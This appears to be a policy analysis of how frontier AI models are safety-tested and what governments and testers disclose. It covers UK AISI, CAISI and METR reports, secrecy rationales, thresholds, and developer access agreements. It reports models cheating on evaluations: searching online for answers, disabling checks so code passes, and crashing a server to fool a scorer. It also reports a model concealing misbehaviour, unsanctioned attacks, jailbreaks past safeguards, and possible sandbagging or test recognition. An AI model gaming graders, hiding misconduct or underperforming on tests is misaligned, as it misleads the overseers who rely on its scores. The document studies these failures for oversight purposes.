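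The choice also changes whether Sol ranks below Mythos Preview or far above it, as The Decoder pointed out. Mythos Preview had earlier achieved a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are as long as 16 hours, so any estimate in that range is shaky even when no model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Someone who saw "11.3 hours" beside that conclusion would naturally assume the number supported it.

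The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score from any of those tests is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how the institute handled cheating when scoring.

### What "no serious risk found" leaves open

Suppose a government announces that it has tested a model and found no serious risk. That statement would be true if specialists had spent two months trying and failing to get the model's help with a biological weapon. It would also be true if one engineer had run a set of hacking puzzles over a weekend and never tested biology. Readers could take reassurance about biological weapons from the first test, but little reassurance of any kind from the second.

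Readers need to know which risks the testers examined because a finding about one risk seldom carries over to another. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had concentrated on what the model could do rather than on whether it reliably pursued the goals people gave it. On the question of goals, METR relied on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI had shared, and noted that Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. A summary that said only "METR found Sol below the critical level" would be accurate but would omit these details.

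Even a stated scope can mislead if the model never reaches the part of the test that matters. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office-computer sections, before reaching the industrial equipment. UK AISI warned against taking this failure as evidence that the model could not attack such equipment.

How much effort a test allows the model can matter as much as what the test covers. In its long-running series of hacking tasks, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit. When UK AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well. A tester who had stopped at 2.5 million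 tokens could have honestly reported that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably solve one of the tasks.

A report that a model failed every attempt at an attack is reassuring only if there were many attempts. If a model fails all ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate still runs from 0 to about 28%. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

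Two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of task matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite". UK AISI later tested Astra on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Someone could therefore accurately report either that GPT-6 Astra solved no elite challenges or that it beat the British government's hardest test in every completed run.

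"Zero Energy" also shows that readers need to know a test's conditions to interpret an alarming result, just as they do for a reassuring one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI disabled the models' safeguards and had no security staff watching the network. It had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. All of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company.

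The test conditions may also have hidden some of the models' ability, since a larger budget, better software around the model, or a human guiding it could have improved the results. UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI described its findings as the models' minimum abilities. That minimum applies to the simulated network, and the test is a poor guide to how often the models would succeed in a real one.

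### What a reader may infer when a detail is missing

A reported success is easier to interpret without the details than a reported failure. If readers know only that Heron took over a simulated network in 30% of attempts, they can still conclude that some version of Heron did so at least once under some conditions. If they knew only that Heron had failed, they could not tell whether the model was weak, the safeguards were strong, the budget was small or the test was broken.

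| Missing detail | What a reader may still infer | What a reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model did, or failed to do, the specific thing reported | That other risks are low, or that anyone tested them |
| Checkpoint | Some version of the model got this score | That the released version would, or that two scores under one name describe the same model |
| Access and safeguards | A success shows that the model is capable of the task in at least one configuration | How often a customer could get the same result, or whether a failure came from weak ability or strong safeguards |
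| Method: harness and elicitation | A success shows a minimum level of ability | The model's upper limit, or its rank against a model tested in another way |
| Method: scoring | The model met whatever standard the testers applied | That it did the task as intended, or that another tester would reach a similar figure |
| Number of attempts and uncertainty | A success rate above zero means that the model succeeded at least once | The long-run success rate, or that a gap between two models is real |
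| What was done about it | The problem existed in the version tested | That it persists, or that anyone has fixed it |

How a reader should act on an incomplete result depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the "Zero Energy" test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still told organisations to strengthen their defences. He thought the newest models can probably break into some British organisations unaided, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported. For someone defending a network, it is prudent to treat the score as the minimum the model can do. A company choosing a model to handle its customers' data cannot tell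 from a hacking score, low or high, whether the product's safeguards work.

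## Which reasons for secrecy hold, and for which details

Governments have five good reasons to keep parts of a test private. Publishing the details might help someone build a weapon, spoil a test that officials want to use again, expose a flaw that nobody has fixed, reveal a company's secrets, or show a rival state what the government can attack and defend. But each reason covers only some of the details, and several stop applying over time. For example, a government that has good reason to withhold a recipe for a virus may have no good reason to withhold the name of the model it tested.

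### Knowledge that could help an attacker

A serious test of a model's ability in biology produces dangerous material. To find out whether a model can help someone make a virus, testers need expert questions about the steps where amateurs fail, a marking guide with the right answers, and a record of everything the model wrote. Together, these come close to a manual. UK AISI says its staff also learn how to draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards, and that their work might produce AI systems riskier than the ones they received. If testers retrain a model to be better at chemistry, they have to guard the retrained copy.

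Hacking tests are dangerous in a slightly different way, because attackers could train models on them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that detailed offensive benchmarks could guide malicious actors in evaluating or improving their own systems. For example, a criminal group could run a freely downloadable model thousands of times on a hacking task with an automatic scorer and train it to repeat whatever works.

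For biology, this reason for secrecy does not weaken with time, since a working protocol will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today. It is also a reason to withhold the details from most officials and company staff. The developer needs to know what its model wrote to stop it from writing it again, but in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security.

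But this reason justifies withholding only part of the method and very little of the result. Readers can't learn virology from a statement that a model gave usable help in 12 of 40 conversations. The best argument for withholding more is that criminals could use published scores to choose a model if the models are named, especially one with weak safeguards. That could justify delaying publication while the developer strengthens the safeguards. It is a weaker argument for never naming the model, because a criminal can try several models in an afternoon. CAISI named o1 when it published the model's biology scores, but most were below those of human experts, and CAISI might have been more cautious with an alarming result.

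### Tests that officials want to use again

CAISI has shown how easily a test score can stop measuring skill. In late 2025 it described using a language-model tool to search its old test records for cheating. Staff then checked each successful case by hand. Hamin and Edelman, who presented the findings, distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

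| Test | How models cheated | Minimum share of records with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: public hacking puzzles | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: public software repairs | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench: attacks on known software flaws, partly private | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

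On Cybench, only two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, succeeded by searching online. CAISI published part of a record in which GPT-5 downloads walkthroughs, searches them for text formatted like a flag and submits what it finds. Many more models tried to cheat than succeeded. All of them guessed at flags on at least one Cybench task, and no guess was right.

The low averages also hide differences between models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that passed the checks without properly fixing the problem in 5 of 498 software tasks (1%), while CAISI found no such cases for the other models. This difference would hardly change a ranking, but the method could miss cases, and CAISI presented its figures as minimums.

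Keeping the questions private would have prevented the Cybench searches, since the walkthroughs exist only because the puzzles were used in public competitions. Secrecy helps less when testers build a task from a real software bug, because the fix may be online even if the test is not. Testers then also have to restrict the model's internet access.

Keeping a test private did not prevent models from gaming the grader either. The highest rate of cheating was on CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scorer recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. The tests differ in too many ways to blame the higher rate on privacy, but a private test can clearly have a faulty scorer. The outside developers of the public CVE-Bench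 later closed several such loopholes and described them in a blog post, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes in its own test.

Testers are justified in hiding a test's questions and answers from the public and, above all, from developers, who could train on them. This reason no longer applies once the testers retire the test. Auditors can see the questions without compromising the test, and testers can publish the results from the start. CAISI, for example, published PortBench's scores but not its tasks.

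### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

A tester may find a way past a model's safeguards, or the model may find a hole in ordinary software, such as a web server that thousands of companies run. Publishing either before it is fixed would give attackers a working tool. A software flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch, which may be long after the maker has written it. The June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), prepares for many such discoveries by creating a clearinghouse where government and industry will find and check software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

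The developer has to learn about a flaw in its model immediately and in full, but it should not see the held-out questions. Testers can often show the flaw without revealing those questions by demonstrating the same trick on a different one.

Once a developer fixes a flaw, the reason for keeping it secret largely disappears. Anthropic could describe how CAISI's testers had got past its safeguards because it had already fixed the flaws they used. But some weaknesses, such as the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found, may never be fully fixed, because a developer who blocks one version of an attack may leave a close variant open. Secrecy that lasts until the flaw is fixed could then last for ever, so the tester needs a deadline. After that date, the tester could tell the public that a way past the safeguards exists and how long it took to find, while keeping the technique secret. UK AISI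 has published such times without naming the models, so customers can't use the figures.

A developer may also want to hide a flaw because it knew about the flaw when it released the product. An outsider can't easily tell this motive from a concern for security, which is another argument for a fixed date.

### Company secrets and release plans

A developer who gives officials an unreleased model reveals that it exists, how good it is, where it is weak and perhaps when it will go on sale. Competitors could use this information to time their own launches, and investors could trade on it. A leak would also hurt the government, because a company that takes part voluntarily can refuse next time. UK AISI therefore handles such information under government rules for commercially sensitive material, and the June order provides for nondisclosure terms and protection of intellectual property.

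American drug regulation is a useful guide to how long this kind of secrecy should last. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not normally disclose even that an application exists until it sends the company an approval letter. For some types of application, data on safety and effectiveness become open to disclosure as soon as the FDA sends that letter.

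Even the early secrecy may protect little. Researchers found that companies disclose almost all of their own applications to the FDA, according to *Why Doesn't FDA Publicly Disclose All NDAs and BLAs?* (Brennan, 2019). AI companies also disclose their own submissions, as OpenAI did with Astra. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said in July 2026 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

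An AI model's release is the equivalent of the approval letter. From then on, the model's name is public and competitors can test it themselves. Some secrets remain valuable, such as how the developer trained the model or how its filters work. But a tester can report that the cyber filters were off, or that the checkpoint was three weeks older than the released version, without revealing any of those secrets. Models that never go on sale are a harder case because their names could stay private indefinitely, though officials could still include them in a total.

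### What a test reveals about the state that ran it

A government that tests hacking ability well will draw on what its spies know. Hickok, though critical of the June order, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the NSA tested a model on an attack technique it uses itself, publishing the task would reveal the technique. A result can be just as sensitive. A rival who read that Heron could break into a particular make of power-station controller would learn that the attack is possible and that Washington knows about it. Even the threshold could be sensitive if officials set it at the point where a model can get past federal networks' defences.

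These concerns can last for years, and people without a security clearance can't check whether they are genuine, which makes this reason the easiest to overuse. It can also conflict with fixing flaws. If a government keeps a software hole secret so its own hackers can use it, the hole stays open to other hackers too.

Intelligence value can justify hiding particular targets, techniques and findings from the public, foreign governments and company staff without security clearances, but not from legislators who have them. It also doesn't justify hiding the fact that the government tests leading AI models for hacking ability, because any competent foreign intelligence service will assume that it does.

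### The case for keeping the whole framework private

The Semafor column that defends the unpublished White House framework makes the intelligence argument and also argues that evaluators can't yet certify that a model is safe. It compares AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and technical progress to become safe. One could add that a pass mark published now might suggest more certainty than anyone has.

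But immature science doesn't justify keeping a standard secret, because officials can publish it and label it provisional. The less sure officials are of their methods, the more they need others to find the mistakes. The Semafor columnist also writes that safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes, and people can learn only from mistakes they hear about. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

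Critics also point out that the government does not use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars. The Semafor columnist concedes that such secrecy does not inspire confidence. Hickok notes that regulators of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits all use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

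The comparison works well for rules and results, but less well for the tests themselves. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

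In September 2015 the EPA responded by adding tests that it would not describe to carmakers. *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015) quotes the official in charge as saying, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." AI testers have a similar problem, since a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The EPA's example therefore supports keeping some test conditions secret. But the legal limit on emissions remained public, and the EPA announced that it was adding tests.

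The leaked details of the White House framework would be of little use to a hacker. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, and excludes models that anyone can download. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The sources also said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Publishing such vague terms might be embarrassing, but it would pose little danger. The intelligence argument may still be sound for the classified benchmark and threshold.

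### Would developers stop just below a published threshold?

The most serious objection to publishing a threshold is that developers would aim just below it. Suppose officials announced that any model that takes over Heron's simulated network in at least 30% of attempts must be reviewed. A developer could stop training at a checkpoint that scores 28%, train the model to do badly on this kind of task, or make little effort to draw out its abilities and report the low score. It could also add the missing skill after the review. UK AISI has raised a related concern, that someone might manipulate an AI system into failing particular tests.

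Thresholds based on computing power show how developers can get around published criteria. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) discusses rules that apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations, or 10²⁵ in the European Union. A developer can plan a training run to stay just under the limit. More efficient training produces the same ability with fewer operations, and fine-tuning can add abilities later at little cost. De Mooy still favours a public trigger, but only as an initial screen, backed by tests of dangerous abilities and the authority to update the criteria.

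A developer can aim precisely at a computing threshold because it can count its own operations, but it can't aim that precisely at a score on a test it hasn't seen. If the government gives Heron 20 attempts, six successes would reach the 30% threshold. If the developer had reduced Heron's true success rate to 25%, the model would still have about a 38% chance of reaching the threshold. To cut that risk to about 5%, the developer would have to lower the true rate to roughly 14%, less than half the published figure. If the model really is that much weaker, that is a good outcome. If its low test scores only hide what it can do, the testers have the same problem as the EPA had with Volkswagen, and they need unfamiliar tests and enough access to retrain the model.

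Keeping the threshold secret would do little to stop a developer from hiding a model's ability, since the developer can make the model score as low as possible. Volkswagen knew the legal emissions limit, but its deception depended on its cars recognizing the test.

The American arrangement is also poorly targeted, because the companies best able to exploit the rules know more about them than outsiders who might notice the exploitation. Officials can share their classified assessments with developers, and a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. A company that asked about successive checkpoints would learn roughly where the threshold lies by seeing when the answer changed from no to yes. The unclassified framework has been even less secret within the industry. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big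 companies have read it, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The temptation to game the threshold also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. In a truly voluntary scheme, a company that doesn't want a review can decline one. But companies may not feel free to decline. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls. The objection to publishing the threshold is strongest where developers test their own models and decide whether to notify the government, because they would then know exactly what score to stay under.

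Export controls also offer a precedent for disclosure. De Mooy notes that for decades they have included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Governments could likewise publish which abilities trigger a review of an AI model and keep the tasks that measure them secret. UK AISI has said it eventually wants to define in advance which test results would count as above a threshold. If publishing an exact threshold would expose a weakness in national defences, officials could withhold the figure and still publish the kinds of ability it covers, the standard of evidence and what happens to a model that exceeds it.

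### What can stay secret after release

Once a model is on sale, none of the five reasons justifies hiding that a government tested it. Nobody can build a weapon or break into a network with that information, and companies already announce it when it suits them. De Mooy similarly argues that classification should not cover the existence, duration or outcome of the US reviews.

The case for withholding the model's name is slightly better. If testers have found an easy way past the model's safeguards, naming it could attract attackers before the developer has fixed the problem. That justifies withholding the name until a set deadline, but not using colour names permanently.

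Governments should also disclose which broad fields were tested, such as biology, hacking and safeguards, and which were not. Officials may have good reason to withhold a more detailed list, which could name a particular pathogen or the make of an industrial controller. An attacker gains little from learning that a field went untested, since this doesn't show that the model is good at it. UK AISI listed the areas of hacking it had skipped in its tests of o1.

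The table shows what each reason can justify withholding from the public when the model is a commercial product. "Until release" means the reason expires when the product goes on sale.

| Detail | Hazardous knowledge | Held-out tests | Unfixed flaws | Company secrets | Intelligence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the test | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Until release | Nothing |
| Scope | Exact dangerous steps, but not broad fields | Nothing beyond the questions | Specific flaw, until fixed | Until release | Specific targets, but not broad fields |
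| Model name and checkpoint | Short delay at most | Nothing | Until fixed or a deadline passes | Until release | Nothing |
| Access and safeguards | Ways to remove safeguards | Nothing | Ways past safeguards, until fixed | Until release; inner workings for longer | Secret government systems used in the test |
| Method | Protocols, attacks and model answers, often indefinitely | Questions and answers, until the test is retired | Working attack, until fixed | Developer's private tools and training methods | Secret techniques, while they remain sensitive |
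| Result and uncertainty | Step-by-step findings, but not overall scores | Nothing | Findings that point to the flaw, until fixed | Until release | Findings about specific targets |
| What was done about it | Nothing, if described in general terms | Nothing | Details of the repair, until it is in place | Until release; inner workings for longer | Specific defences |

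## Who decides what a tester may see and publish

A government tester can report only on the models it gets to test. In the United States and Britain, the developer decides whether to hand over a model, which version to provide and how long the testers may keep it. This gives the developer some control over what the public learns, even if it never asks testers to remove anything from their reports.

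Suppose Heron's testers plan to publish the 30% figure, and the developer thinks it will frighten customers. If the developer's agreement with the government includes a right to review the report, it can ask for changes or a delay. If not, it can still restrict the testers' access next time by giving them a version with every safeguard on, allowing three days instead of ten, or refusing access altogether. The testers know this while they are writing. Without access, they would lose their early warning of what the next model can do, so they might reasonably decide that publishing one unwelcome figure isn't worth the risk. Readers wouldn't know that the figure had been left out.

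### What is known about the American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, as PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* notes. These were memorandums of understanding, which state each side's intentions and usually can't be enforced in court. The companies promised CAISI access to major new models before and after release. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

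Both companies later renegotiated their agreements. OpenAI had done so by August 2025, when its system card for GPT-5 mentioned a newly signed, updated agreement with CAISI. In May 2026, NIST said the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say which terms changed. The explanation was in a notice announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which later disappeared from CAISI's website. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said at the time that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums.

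Neither CAISI nor any of the five companies appears to have published the full text of an agreement, so the public knows the terms only from short descriptions.

| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | CAISI may test models before and after release | How long before release, and whether developers must offer every new model |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether the agreements require this, and for which safeguards |
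| Classified settings | The agreements support testing there | Which tests take place there, and who decides whether the results are classified |
| Use of findings | CAISI shares information within government and encourages voluntary improvements to products | Which agencies receive which findings |
| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer may read, delay or veto a report |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | How, and with how much notice, a developer may end its access agreement |

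The terms on publication matter most to the public. A developer might have the right to check a draft for trade secrets, which is reasonable, or to stop a report altogether. METR, the private non-profit that later measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR explained that this was because OpenAI had given it sensitive information, and that the condition did not apply to the other reports on its website. Disclosing the condition lets readers take OpenAI's approval into account. Readers of a CAISI report can't do the same unless they know whether the developer had a similar right.

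Classified testing also gives government officials a veto over publication. If CAISI tests a model using secret information about federal networks, officials may have to classify the results. The developer could not then publish its score, even if it wanted to.

### When the developer's account is the only one

A developer usually learns what a government test found, even when the government publishes nothing. In that case, the public record of the test is whatever the developer chooses to include in its system card.

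OpenAI's GPT-5 card, one of the more informative examples, reports that CAISI and UK AISI tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. UK AISI found several ways to get past the model's refusals, and one of them also defeated every other layer of protection. OpenAI wrote that it was fixing that one, and that anyone developing such an attack would in practice have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

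OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result. But readers have only OpenAI's account of the finding and its assurance that an attacker would have been caught, and they can't tell whether UK AISI agreed with that assurance. The card also gives no scores from either institute, and neither seems to have published its own full report on GPT-5. Anthropic disclosed less in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. It named the American and British institutes as testers and listed the kinds of catastrophic risk they had examined, but did not report what they found.

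For a few models, readers can compare the developer's account with the governments'. OpenAI's o1 card left out the governments' results, so someone who read only the card would not have known that o1 had a mixed record on their hacking tests, or that UK AISI was withholding its biology findings.

Anthropic's October 2024 announcement of its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more misleading, though it contained nothing false. Anthropic mentioned the joint American and British testing in one sentence, and in the next reported that its own evaluation had found its existing level of protection still appropriate. Readers could naturally assume that the governments had reached a similar view. Four weeks later, the institutes published their finding that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. They noted that other models had the same weakness, but a customer relying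 on those safeguards would still have wanted to know about it, and the announcement gave no hint of the problem.

### The model that UK AISI did not receive

Until September 2026, UK AISI had better access than almost any other government body. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" to receive both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

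Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic did not explain its decision. At about the same time, the company gave an older model, Mythos 5, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

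In its launch post, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. These details come from Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a later Politico article. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials still feared Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

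Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also said that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that the institute's trusted relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

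MPs learned from the letter that Anthropic had not singled out UK AISI. De Zoete explained who had the model, but not why Anthropic limited it to American organisations. He also claimed continued early access to some of the most capable models, which does not rule out missing others.

### The White House request

A possible reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before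 partners received the models.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so the request itself is fairly well supported. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The request's effect on particular models is less certain. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on September 22, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had kept any of these models from UK AISI.

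The American official also told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, since the institute had tested Mythos Preview in April and Astra only weeks before the report. The policy may be newer than the official suggested, or it may let the British test a model after American agencies have gone first. The June executive order similarly lets the US government see a model before other trusted partners do. OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review by early September, so the British tests may have been allowed on that basis.

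Even if UK AISI only has to wait until the American reviewers have had access, the order affects what the public learns, because the American reviewers don't have to publish anything. If UK AISI receives a model shortly before or after its launch, its report will come too late to inform the decision to release the model. After the launch, UK AISI can test the commercial version like any other customer, but it still needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

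Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but Politico describes an awkward choice between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced testers and annoying the White House. On June 12, Lutnick had already sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the company suspended access for all its customers rather than try to separate them by nationality. Lutnick's department also contains CAISI, so he oversees both a tester that relies on developers' goodwill and export controls that can cut a developer off from its customers.

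By October, UK AISI had at least some of its access back. On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he attributed the access to several weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including talks at the United Nations. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

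### Has a tester lost access because of what it published?

There is no public evidence that a developer has cut off a government tester in response to an unwelcome report. The Mythos 5.1 case comes closest, because of its timing. In August, UK AISI published its report on the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. Within weeks, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Kelly mentions both events in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* but doesn't claim that one caused the other.

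The White House request is a more likely explanation than a grudge against UK AISI. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, and most of them had published nothing about its models. Criticism did not end UK AISI's access to OpenAI's models. After UK AISI reported Astra's unsanctioned attacks in September, OpenAI still let it test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

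This doesn't show that testers write freely, because a tester that softened its reports to stay on good terms with a developer would keep its access, and there would be no visible dispute. A developer that withholds a model doesn't have to give a reason, and Anthropic gave none. UK AISI didn't explain why it withheld its o1 biology findings, and a wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI may or may not have been the reason. To find out, an investigator would need to see the drafts and any comments OpenAI made on them.

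### What Parliament has been able to learn

British MPs have been asking since at least May 2024 which developers cooperate. That month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models before release, and to report the developer's justification. Companies had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was concerned by reports that the institute had been unable to access some of the models.

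Ministers have been selective in what they disclose. In January 2026 Narayan answered a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models for testing before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in June a minister volunteered the names of two Anthropic models in the Lords, and in October Narayan himself named Gemini 4 Argon.

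The January question concerned models that were already public, so the need to protect unreleased products doesn't explain his refusal. If ministers name models only when access is good news, MPs can't tell whether silence about a developer means that the developer refused, that nobody asked, or that a test is under way. The public learned from a newspaper that UK AISI had missed Mythos 5.1, and de Zoete's letter came afterwards.

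The committee also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on September 7 that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that the committee needed the meeting to finish gathering evidence for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work.

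By November the committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had concluded that voluntary cooperation wasn't enough. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarizes the committee's report, which lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses. MPs proposed a new regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay a model's deployment. UK AISI would stay separate and supply technical evidence. This separation could help with disclosure, because the institute would no longer have to keep developers happy to retain access.

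A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it could not easily force an American company to hand over an unreleased model if the US government objected. The committee seems to have recognized this, since it also wants the UK to negotiate model access as president of the G20 in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has not gone as far as the committee on companies' duties. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's statement on his evidence to MPs about AI, reports that he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's expertise.

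### Legal powers and confidentiality in the EU

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that Britain and the EU each have what the other lacks. UK AISI could test Mythos Preview and publish its results within days, but Britain had no power to enforce anything. The EU had the law, but Farrell thought its AI Office needed more technical staff and closer contact with political leaders. The Office first advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024, and the post was still empty in April 2026.

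Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and other information. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold talks with the company before the request is sent. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if officials need to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Office can demand access through the developer's software interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

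These powers remove the main source of pressure on UK AISI, because a developer that disliked a published finding could not lawfully refuse the next request. The developer could still cooperate slowly or challenge a decision in court.

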